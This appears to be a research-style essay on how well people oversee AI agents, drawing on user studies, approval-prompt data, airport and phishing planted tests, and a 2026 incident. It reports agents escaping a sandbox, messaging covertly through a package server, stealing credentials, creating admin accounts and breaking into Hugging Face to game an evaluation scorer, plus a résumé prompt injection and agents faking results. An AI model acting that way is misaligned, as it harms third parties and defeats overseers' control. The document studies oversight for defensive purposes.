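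A hijacked agent can also deceive the person it works for. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete ordinary tasks with compromised agents. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé had biased the assistant that was helping people choose the best job candidate. Among people who saw only a warning at the start, 8.6% later said they had noticed something odd or were unsure, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every reply and 25% of those who were interrupted by an alert when the agent produced suspicious output. Even with the alerts, only about 17% could say what was wrong.

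The comparison between warnings is less reliable than it looks. The paper describes groups of about 100 people in its method but lists groups of 183, 60 and 60 in its results. Participants were also questioned only afterwards, so their answers show whether they noticed something but not whether they would have stopped the agent. The paper does report that some participants took the warnings as evidence that the system was safe.

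People have more time when they review finished work, but they still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers each used a coding agent on six small tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, an error that the visible checks did not catch. For instance, one billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

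*Looks Fine to Me* traces where the 71 attempts at these tasks went wrong. Participants did some checking of their own in 65 attempts, but produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35, and recognised what it meant in 30. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, including two that they found by other routes. The most common failure was running checks that could not have revealed the error. Most of these participants would score well in a drill that recorded only whether the overseer opened the log or ran a test.

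Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 failed attempts. Time was more informative than confidence. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time went on repairs. The defects were bugs rather than misbehaviour, so the study is more relevant to understanding an agent's work than to stopping the agent.

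A display that helps people find errors faster can also make their confidence less reliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The team then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants each, the studies could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to count faster detection as an improvement until the hit rate has also risen.

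### Expertise and deference to AI

In these experiments, whether experts did better than novices depended on what they were expert in. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Python beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Li and colleagues found that technical professionals noticed hijacked agents slightly less often than other people (6.8% versus 9.6% with only the opening warning).

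The Monash experiment separates deference to AI from difficulty in spotting an error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise graded 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers right or wrong, so teachers could work out that the exercise deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers randomly attributed the grade to a colleague or an AI system, and each teacher then graded the exercise.

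When the original grade was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had set it gave grades further from the fair one. The difference was 22% after statistical adjustment and about 14% in the raw averages. When the original grade was too lenient, thinking an AI had set it made no reliable difference. Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or called themselves good with technology deferred most to the harsh AI, though the differences between some of these groups were within the margin of error.

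This survey was about one grade and involved no running agent, but the label changed people's corrections even when the evidence was identical. People seem to have taken harshness as a sign of competence. It would be worth testing whether they give the same benefit of the doubt to an agent that sounds strict or cautious.

Together, the studies suggest that knowing the task helps people find errors, but familiarity with AI may not. An organisation choosing overseers for its cluster should probably prefer someone who knows the cluster to someone who only has extensive experience using agents.

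### How long a lesson lasts

Drills are meant to change how people behave afterwards, and of the experiments here, *Looks Fine to Me* comes closest to training overseers and testing them again. Participants did two rounds of three tasks and saw their results after the first. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in round one and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in round two. They were no more likely to check the agent's work in round two, but their checks were better targeted and they more often recognised what the results meant. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

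Feedback may have caused the improvement, but every participant received it, so there is no comparison group to show how much came from practice alone. Participants may also have become more suspicious, as one said that the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The tasks varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, but the improvement remained after an adjustment for this. Both rounds took place in the same session, so the experiment did not test whether the improvement would still be there a month later.

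Each round also included a visible failure, in which the agent's code failed the checks and a comment explained why. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). On its face, this means a single success was enough to cancel the effect of seeing a failure, which would be a serious problem for annual drills.

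However, the samples are tiny, with the 50% coming from twelve people and the 9.1% from six. Even if we treat every attempt as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 29% to 71% and from 0.2% to 41%. The counts also don't quite match the 40% that the paper reports for all silent defects that followed a visible failure, since 13 fixes in 35 attempts is 37%.

Fading vigilance doesn't explain the pattern well. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure had made them more alert only temporarily, their success rate should have later returned to roughly 39%, but it fell to 9%. Chance, or six people who happened to find the tasks hard, must account for some of the drop. The result is a good reason to test overseers again after a run of uneventful work, but it doesn't show how often an organisation should hold drills.

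Other evidence on training is self-reported. Li and colleagues propose a "security flight simulator" in which people can safely encounter hijacked agents. Over 90% of participants who noticed an attack after reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future, but nobody tested whether they were. Participants who missed the attack often reported trusting agents more afterwards, which should concern anyone who runs planted tests without telling people what they missed.

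Just telling people that an AI makes mistakes has some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment on AI advice in a classification task, 93% of those who received a warning said afterwards that they had detected errors, compared with 82% of those who received none. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, published in August 2026, reports that the researchers behind the grading experiment are developing a course in AI oversight for teachers, but gives no results.

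Mitchell and colleagues recommend a wider programme in which overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, learn which kinds of errors to expect, and practise recognising when their attention is flagging. Overseers would also rotate between tasks and share long watches in shifts. *Looks Fine to Me* offers some support for teaching people which errors to expect, since the programmers it studied mostly failed by checking for the wrong thing.

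### If monitors do better, why drill people?

A sceptic could argue from these results that a better monitor should replace the drills. The classifier in Anthropic's study caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and it wasn't subject to fatigue. Even if training tripled the testers' hit rate, they would still catch only about 41% of dangerous commands.

Adding human approval to the classifier would have made little difference in that study. Anthropic reports that the testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so having someone approve every command as well would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were worse at catching the 116 commands the classifier missed than at catching the rest. If they had been equally good at both, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Hossain and colleagues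 also tested an automated gate, and with one agent it cut the share of test runs in which a forbidden action went through from 43% to 5%, with little disruption to legitimate work.

Judging by the numbers, an organisation with a good monitor gains little from drilling people to click through hundreds of routine approval prompts.

 

People still have to do the work that a monitor hands over or cannot do. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. It also missed 7% of a separate set of attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, even after it had been improved using some of those attacks.

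Yan's permission study has the most direct evidence on how well people respond to a monitor's alarms. For 44 participants, a model screened the day's 18 actions, let eight through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time, no better than the 40% among people who judged every action. The prompts described each action but not why the model had flagged it, so a clearer alarm might have worked better.

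Even a good monitor can stop few dangerous actions if people respond poorly to its alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 89% of dangerous actions and refers each one to people who approve 46% of them. Together they stop only 48% of dangerous actions, whereas the monitor would stop 89% if it blocked everything it flagged. The two figures come from different experiments, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why alarm handling needs testing. None of these experiments tested the harder case, in which an alarm calls someone into a long session she has not been following.

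People also have to judge ambiguous cases, where the right answer depends on facts or wishes unavailable to the monitor. Players of the scalex.dev game split almost evenly over a command to read a settings file, which would leak any passwords the developer keeps there but is otherwise harmless. In Yan's study, half of the people answering the model's referrals approved $12 of travel insurance that the user had not requested. These results show that people disagree, but not whether they judge well, because the user or computer was imaginary. A proper test would use the overseer's own systems and answers that people who know those systems had agreed on beforehand.

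None of these experiments tested whether people will stop an agent when stopping it would set back their work. Anthropic's testers only had to refuse a prompt, and participants in the study of manipulative websites could skip a recording. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were looking at finished code, which did no damage while they thought. Nobody had to interrupt a running agent, lose hours of progress if the suspicion was wrong, explain the delay to colleagues, or find out whether the stop had worked. People who lose nothing by stopping an agent have little reason to hesitate, so an experiment could begin to test this by deducting part of a participant's pay for every needless stop.

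## Records of real use and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

People who stop an agent at work lose time and annoy their colleagues, so records of real use can show things that the experiments could not. Usage statistics cover many people but include very little about any single decision, while an incident report describes one case in far more detail.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many people click through by reflex. But it grants that most prompts are probably for safe commands, and a careful user would approve nearly all of those too. Let p be the share of prompts that the user ought to refuse, h her hit rate and f her false-alarm rate. Then

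share refused = p × h + (1 − p) × f.

The records give only the overall refusal rate, which is 3%. Suppose one prompt in a thousand deserves refusal. A user who catches every one of those, and also refuses 2.9% of harmless commands because she changed her mind or prefers another approach, has the same 3% rate as a user who catches none of them and refuses 3.0% of harmless commands.

| Share of prompts that deserve refusal | False-alarm rate if she catches them all | False-alarm rate if she catches none |
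|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 0% | 3.1% |

The 97% approval rate in the bottom row is compatible with perfect judgement. Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which prompts were dangerous, and the study of 1,053 testers could report one only because its organisers had planted the command. Decision times would also help, because a user who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it, but Anthropic's figures don't include them. The 39% rejection rate for plans does show that users don't accept everything the agent proposes.

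The 97% also leaves out everyone who has stopped seeing prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system). By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

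These habits could bias the approval rate in either direction. Rules let routine commands run without a prompt, so the remaining prompts should be riskier than average, which makes a 97% approval rate look worse. But the people with the least patience for prompts are no longer counted, so those who still answer them may be unusually careful. Sessions without prompts are also becoming more common, because Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026.

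Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison comes closer to measuring reduced harm than an approval rate does, but users chose their own mode. Someone changing a production database has good reason to keep approvals on, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions and can't be converted into rates for all sessions.

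*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that software developers do a lot of their oversight outside approval prompts. A developer who sets tight permissions, rejects two plans and then clicks through forty prompts has overseen the agent more than her approval rate suggests, though she may still miss an important prompt.

### An unplanned test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the people responsible for the agents to expect trouble, and they had several chances to notice and stop the agents.

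OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in isolated computing environments called sandboxes, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents exploited flaws in a shared server that supplied software packages, and used it to leave one another messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face by exploiting flaws in its systems and using credentials that its users had accidentally made public.

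The evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The timeline below draws on the technical report that OpenAI published in August and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

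| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Reached the internet without permission and exchanged messages | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network, a day after gaining administrator rights on the package server | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
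| July 4–6 | Overloaded the package server until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken it over, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 7–8 | Got back onto the internet by 00:06 on July 8 | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face and gained high-level access to several of its clusters | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and removed the attacker |
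| July 16–17 | Were still attacking OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, source unknown. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | An alert fired at 12:03. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face, blocked the evaluation and went public |
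| July 23–29 | | OpenAI shut down the family of models mainly responsible and found one more running copy on July 29 |

### Where the response broke down

Until early July, OpenAI staff repeatedly noticed some of what the agents were doing. An internal team saw agents on the message board and on the internet almost eight weeks before the company began stopping the runs. On June 27, responders worked out that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised letting the evaluation continue, and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

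OpenAI gives no reason for that advice, but one plausible explanation is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack. A network scan would cause alarm in an accounting department, but in a hacking test it can look like part of the task, just as killing processes looks routine on a cluster. To recognize a scan that goes beyond the test, a responder has to know the evaluation's boundaries, and an on-call security engineer may not have been told them.

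On July 5 the responders found that agents had taken over the package server, and they treated this as a server problem. They closed the hole, rebuilt the server and let evaluations resume without checking whether the agents had stopped doing what broke it. Within about a day, agents had found another way out. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered, although the June 27 responders had already identified the board. In a company, different people handle different links of the six from noticing to recovery, and what one of them knows may never reach the next.

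After July 8, agents spent days inside another company's systems without anyone at OpenAI noticing. OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had by then tuned its monitoring to recognise these behaviours. Paging the team also might not have stopped the agents, since the June 27 alert reached people and the run still continued.

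Hugging Face noticed sooner, probably after about two days. Its notice, dated Thursday, July 16, said the intrusion happened over a weekend and was detected "earlier this week". An AI system that sorts security alerts had connected several suspicious signals. Hugging Face may have had earlier chances to notice. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, a blog post by the security vendor Kaspersky, criticises the company because nobody reacted when its defences blocked numerous intrusion attempts over several days.

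Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged actions, most of which had failed, to understand what had happened. It used AI and finished in hours instead of days. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the first models it tried, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team then switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. Exercise organisers would discover a problem like this only if they gave participants raw logs containing realistic attack code, rather than a summary, and let them use the tools they would use in a real incident.

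At first, neither company knew whose agents were responsible for the break-in. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that the agents were running on OpenAI's models. The companies made the connection almost by accident. On July 20, nine days after the break-in and four days after the public disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found among the agents' files. It learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because an attacker had used them. Willison (2026) highlights this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, so an exercise confined to one company would need a control team to play the other.

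Stopping the agents also took time. The July 19 alert fired at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Over the following hours, responders disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They found the last running copy from the model family ten days after the alert. A drill that ended with the order to stop would have counted the shutdown as complete before OpenAI had finished it.

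The day of the week may have mattered too. June 27 was a Saturday, and July 5 and July 19 were Sundays. The intrusion at Hugging Face also began on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The timing could be a coincidence, but a drill on a weekday afternoon would not have tested the people who had to answer these alerts, or how hard it was to reach anyone else.

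### Noticing, interpretation or authority

The evidence suggests that before July 7, the main problems were that people misinterpreted what they saw and failed to pass it on. From July 8 to July 19, it suggests that people did not notice what was happening. It is harder to establish whether anyone lacked the authority to halt the run. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, but does not say who made the decision or whether an on-call engineer could have stopped the evaluation alone.

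OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules left some doubt about who had that authority. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives they worried about poor monitoring of models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. An engineer who knew this would hesitate to halt an evaluation on a Saturday. Still, the warnings were about monitoring in general, and nothing published shows that schedule pressure influenced the June 27 advice.

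An organisation worried that its staff would miss an alert should slip a staged one among the usual alerts, without warning and outside office hours. That would do little to test whether staff interpret alerts correctly, because the June 27 responders investigated their alert promptly. To test interpretation, organisers could stage an evaluation in which hacking is the task, have an agent step outside its boundaries, and require the responder to identify which actions were out of bounds. Organisers could also divide the evidence as it was divided at OpenAI, showing one team the message board and another the failed server, and record whether the person who approves the restart hears about both.

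An exercise that tests authority needs some resistance. Someone from the control team could play a research lead who objects that a pause will ruin three weeks of work. The organisers would record whether the engineer stops the run anyway, whom she calls first and how long she waits for an answer. If she knows the agent is out of bounds but spends forty minutes looking for a manager, more training in reading logs will not help.

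Under OpenAI's new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive. Responders who are still unsure should therefore pause, which in signal detection terms lowers the decision criterion. On July 19, a pause at 12:33 would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets, assuming the alert had counted as severe and the pause had worked. The rule might also have changed the outcome on June 27, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

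Such a rule could become less effective over time, because responders may learn to declare false positives quickly if most pages turn out to be harmless and every pause annoys a research team. A fair drill would therefore include harmless alerts that look serious, and score needless pauses as well as missed ones. OpenAI is also building tools that end an evaluation when nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. Someone would still have to decide when it is safe to restart, the decision that went wrong on July 7.

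### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI attributes the slow response to weak escalation of early warning signs and to a gap between specialties. Agent misbehaviour does not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it can take people from several teams. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests. In its technical report, it calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This description is fair but gives little reassurance about future incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing.

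OpenAI published two accounts on the same day. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have", and only the blog post's wording amounts to admitting a mistake.

Outside readers were harsher. Axios concluded that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Forlini judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and noted that the company had left out the instructions it gave the agents. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the outside investigation more frightening than the incident itself.

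Those limits matter for studying human oversight because the most important human decisions fell outside the investigators' remit. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13, after the June 27 advice and the July 5 repair but before the July 19 alert. They received about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought. The security company CrowdStrike also checked key findings, but it was advising OpenAI and its lawyers.

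### What a single case cannot show

Even a complete account of this incident would not show how often people catch misbehaving agents. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody has published how often engineers saw something odd and stopped the agent. Without that number, the 44 failures could come from excellent oversight of a vast number of runs or poor oversight of far fewer.

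The June 27 decision is hard to judge for the same reason. If the on-call staff had investigated 200 network scans that month and found nothing wrong with the other 199, letting the run continue would look like a reasonable habit that failed once. It would look much worse if this was the only such alert all month. OpenAI has not said how many such alerts there were. In an exercise, the organisers know how many failures they staged, so they can calculate the share that participants caught.

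Hindsight also makes the signals look clearer than they were, because a timeline written afterwards leaves out the harmless alerts, other emergencies and everything else the responders were seeing. This is a good reason to judge the handling of the late-May sighting leniently, since it may have looked like a curiosity. It is a weaker excuse for the handling of June 27, because by then the responders had established that agents were communicating through an improvised channel and moving through the network.

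The companies that wrote the main accounts also have reputations to protect, and OpenAI faces legal risk. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and that other states have asked it to preserve documents. Accounts can change considerably once outsiders see the evidence. In late July, the accepted story was that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to find answers to the test, but METR and Redwood Research read the transcripts and found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. There is no comparable public record of what the on-call staff were thinking on June 27. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents. To help people design exercises, those investigations would need to include interviews with the staff who answered the alerts, held soon enough that they still remember what they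 thought was happening.

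## Planted tests during ordinary work

In a planted test, the organisers insert the failures themselves, so they can count the ones people miss. Incident records lack this count. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than twenty years. Many companies also send staff simulated phishing emails, which imitate messages designed to steal passwords or get people to open harmful files.

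### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb. Threat image projection shows them fictional threats by merging a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately tells her whether it was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag. If she doesn't respond to a planted image in time, a message tells her she missed it, as Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

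Airports typically plant threats in 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The more frequent targets are meant to counteract screeners' tendency to miss rare ones, and the feedback is meant to keep screeners motivated. Airports also use the scores to judge individual screeners. Under European Union rules, a screener who scores too low must take extra training.

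The evidence that planted images improve the detection of real weapons is weak. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. The average hit rate rose over four years, but the study had no comparison group working without planted images. Screeners may also have learned to recognise the pictures. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each and showed every weapon from four angles, so the libraries contained roughly 500 weapons in total. A typical screener saw 345 planted images every six months. Even if the airport replaced a tenth of its images each year, a screener who stayed all four years would have seen each weapon about four times.

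Some planted images also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the software had put the object in an impossible position, such as through the heel of a shoe, or because no attacker would leave a gun on top of a small purse. They judged 65% unrealistic when the threat was added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was added to a bag, where clutter hides awkward placement. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the method still works because most images look real, but they warn that screeners could start looking for signs of a fake instead of for weapons.

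### How many plants make a fair score

The scores are better at comparing screeners than at predicting how many real weapons they will find. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

In the first six months, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. When a score affects someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would take about 3.9 times as many images, or roughly 360 per screener. By the last six months, most screeners were finding nearly all the planted images, so their scores differed less and reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener saw. Buser and colleagues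 therefore advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items. Screeners caught 79% of the items in these covert tests, a lower share than for planted images. A screener one standard deviation above average on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study found a modest correlation between results on the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another, so the link may not hold everywhere.

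### Human testers at the checkpoint

Covert tests can produce far worse results. In 2015, undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported. If the attempts were a fair sample, checkpoints were probably stopping between 1% and 12% of such attempts. According to Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, the department's inspector general told Congress that the testers had no specialised background or training.

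Covert testers could exploit a failure anywhere in the checkpoint, so these figures don't mean that American screeners recognise only 4% of weapons on an X-ray. In one test, a metal detector sounded and staff stopped the tester, but the pat-down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The inspector general later testified that the audit covered the software that flags suspicious objects as well as the screeners (Roth (2016), in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA*). Planted images, by contrast, test only how well a person reads the screen. Similarly, an engineer might refuse every planted command, but a real one could still bypass her, for example because the agent has a permission that nobody remembers granting.

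Results can also depend on who runs the tests. Zenko describes an audit of the tests that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs at US airport checkpoints. Screeners at 40 airports did worse when outside contractors ran the tests than they had when local TSA staff ran them. Officials at seven of the ten airports contacted said it was hard to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. A company whose own safety team writes all the planted tests could have the same problem, because overseers may recognise a colleague's style or hear about the test over lunch.

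Testing also achieves little if nobody acts on the results. TSA headquarters neither required local directors to follow recommendations from its covert tests nor tracked whether they did. Some airports also failed to send in complete results for their planted images. TSA corrected this after the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended it. After the 2015 failures, TSA opened a training academy and changed its procedures. Two years later, lawmakers still called the test results poor, though Good Morning America reported an improvement.

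### Learning from a fake email

Simulated phishing provides better evidence on whether people learn from failing a planted test, because two large studies assigned training at random. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company that sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees were assigned to see a training page if they fell for one, for instance by entering a password. The page explained the mistake and offered a video and quizzes, but reading it was optional.

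The group assigned to training fell for 2,730 emails, about 4.6% of those it was sent, compared with 2,155, or about 3.7%, in the other group. One possible reason is that the page made people feel protected. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of respondents who remembered the page said that it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire.

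Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found that training had a small benefit. They sent 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Employees who clicked saw either an error page or one of four kinds of training. Failure rates in the trained groups were on average 1.7 percentage points lower than in the untrained group. Recent completion of the mandatory annual security course made no detectable difference.

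The choice of email mattered far more than the training. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. If a company planted an obvious deletion in March and a subtle data leak in April, its overseers could seem to have become much worse at catching problems when only the test had changed. Assigning the planted tests at random, so that different people see different ones in the same month, would avoid this mistake.

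Ho and colleagues also found that this kind of training reaches few people because only those who fail an exercise receive it. Typically about 10% of staff fail each exercise, although 56% clicked on at least one email during the study. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who left it unfinished, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

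The phishing results apply best to overseers who are mainly doing something else. An employee who gets one fake email a month resembles a developer who sees an occasional planted error while using an agent to write code. A screener who sees 13 planted images a week gets far more practice, and finding threats is her job, so she is more like someone who reviews agents' requests all day. The phishing trials therefore can't rule out a benefit from frequent planted tests, but they give little reason to expect much benefit from an occasional one followed by a web page.

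Lain and colleagues had more success with a warning above suspicious emails, which reduced clicks by about two thirds. But the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. The trial also showed that a group can respond quickly even when many of its members don't. About 10% of the employees' reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. When several overseers can see the same agent, an organisation should measure how soon the first one raises the alarm as well as how many miss the problem.

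### Planting errors in an agent's work

Mitchell and colleagues propose using the same method on people who oversee AI agents. They suggest that the organisation plant known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. A missed canary would be evidence that the overseer's judgement had slipped, and could trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining. The studies they cite for testing people this way come from baggage screening, not from a company that already tests overseers of AI agents.

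Suppose an engineer approves commands for agents on a computing cluster. The testing software would occasionally hold back a real request and show her a dangerous one instead. The planted request must fit the agent's current task and the log above it to be convincing. If the agent has spent the past hour correcting spelling, a command to delete a database would obviously be a test. Planted requests based on the organisation's own near misses are more likely to fit, and they should include mistakes that look like helpful initiative as well as obvious sabotage.

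As in Anthropic's study with the swapped command, the planted command must never run. In the safest design, the software that displays it has no connection to the agent's tools, so clicking "approve" only records a miss. The reviewer then sees the real request and decides on it separately, just as a screener looks again at the bag. The organisers should also keep the planted command out of the agent's record, because the agent might act on it.

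The test needs a second safeguard in case the engineer copies the command into her own terminal. Naming a database that doesn't exist would make the command harmless, but a careful engineer would look it up and recognise the test. A decoy database with realistic but worthless contents solves both problems, though someone has to build and maintain it.

Planting errors in finished work is riskier. In *Looks Fine to Me*, silent defects could do no damage because the code was for a study, but a planted bug in a company's billing software might reach customers. The organisers should put the bug in a copy made for review, prevent anyone from merging that copy, and restore the original as soon as the reviewer has decided.

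### Telling people at once

The engineer should learn the truth immediately after her decision, whether or not she caught the planted test. If nobody tells her, she may trust the agent more after missing the test, as Li and colleagues found, or, having caught it, spend the afternoon investigating an attack that never happened. To test whether she can stop a running agent, however, the organisers would have to wait until she had tried before telling her, and have a control team ready to step in.

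Frequent tests can also teach people to dismiss real alarms. If one request in 10,000 is a real failure and one in 100 is a plant, about 99% of the dangerous requests a reviewer sees will be plants, so she would nearly always be right to think "this is probably a test". That does no harm if she still clicks to refuse the request. It is more dangerous when the response is disruptive, such as halting a training run at 3 a.m. or waking a manager. The rule should be to act first and find out afterwards whether the alarm was real, with no credit for correctly guessing that it was a test.

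Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contained no planted image. So when an engineer refuses a request that wasn't planted, the feedback should tell her that the request was real and that somebody needs to investigate it.

### How often to plant

Planting tests more often produces a reliable score sooner but takes up more of people's time. The table is based on an overseer who makes 200 decisions a day and on two targets from the airport study. About 100 plants are enough to compare groups when the plants are reasonably difficult, and a reliability of 0.9 requires 480 on average.

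| Share of requests planted | Plants per working day | Working days to reach 100 | Working days to reach 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 500 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 2 | 50 | 240 |
| 3% | 6 | 17 | 80 |

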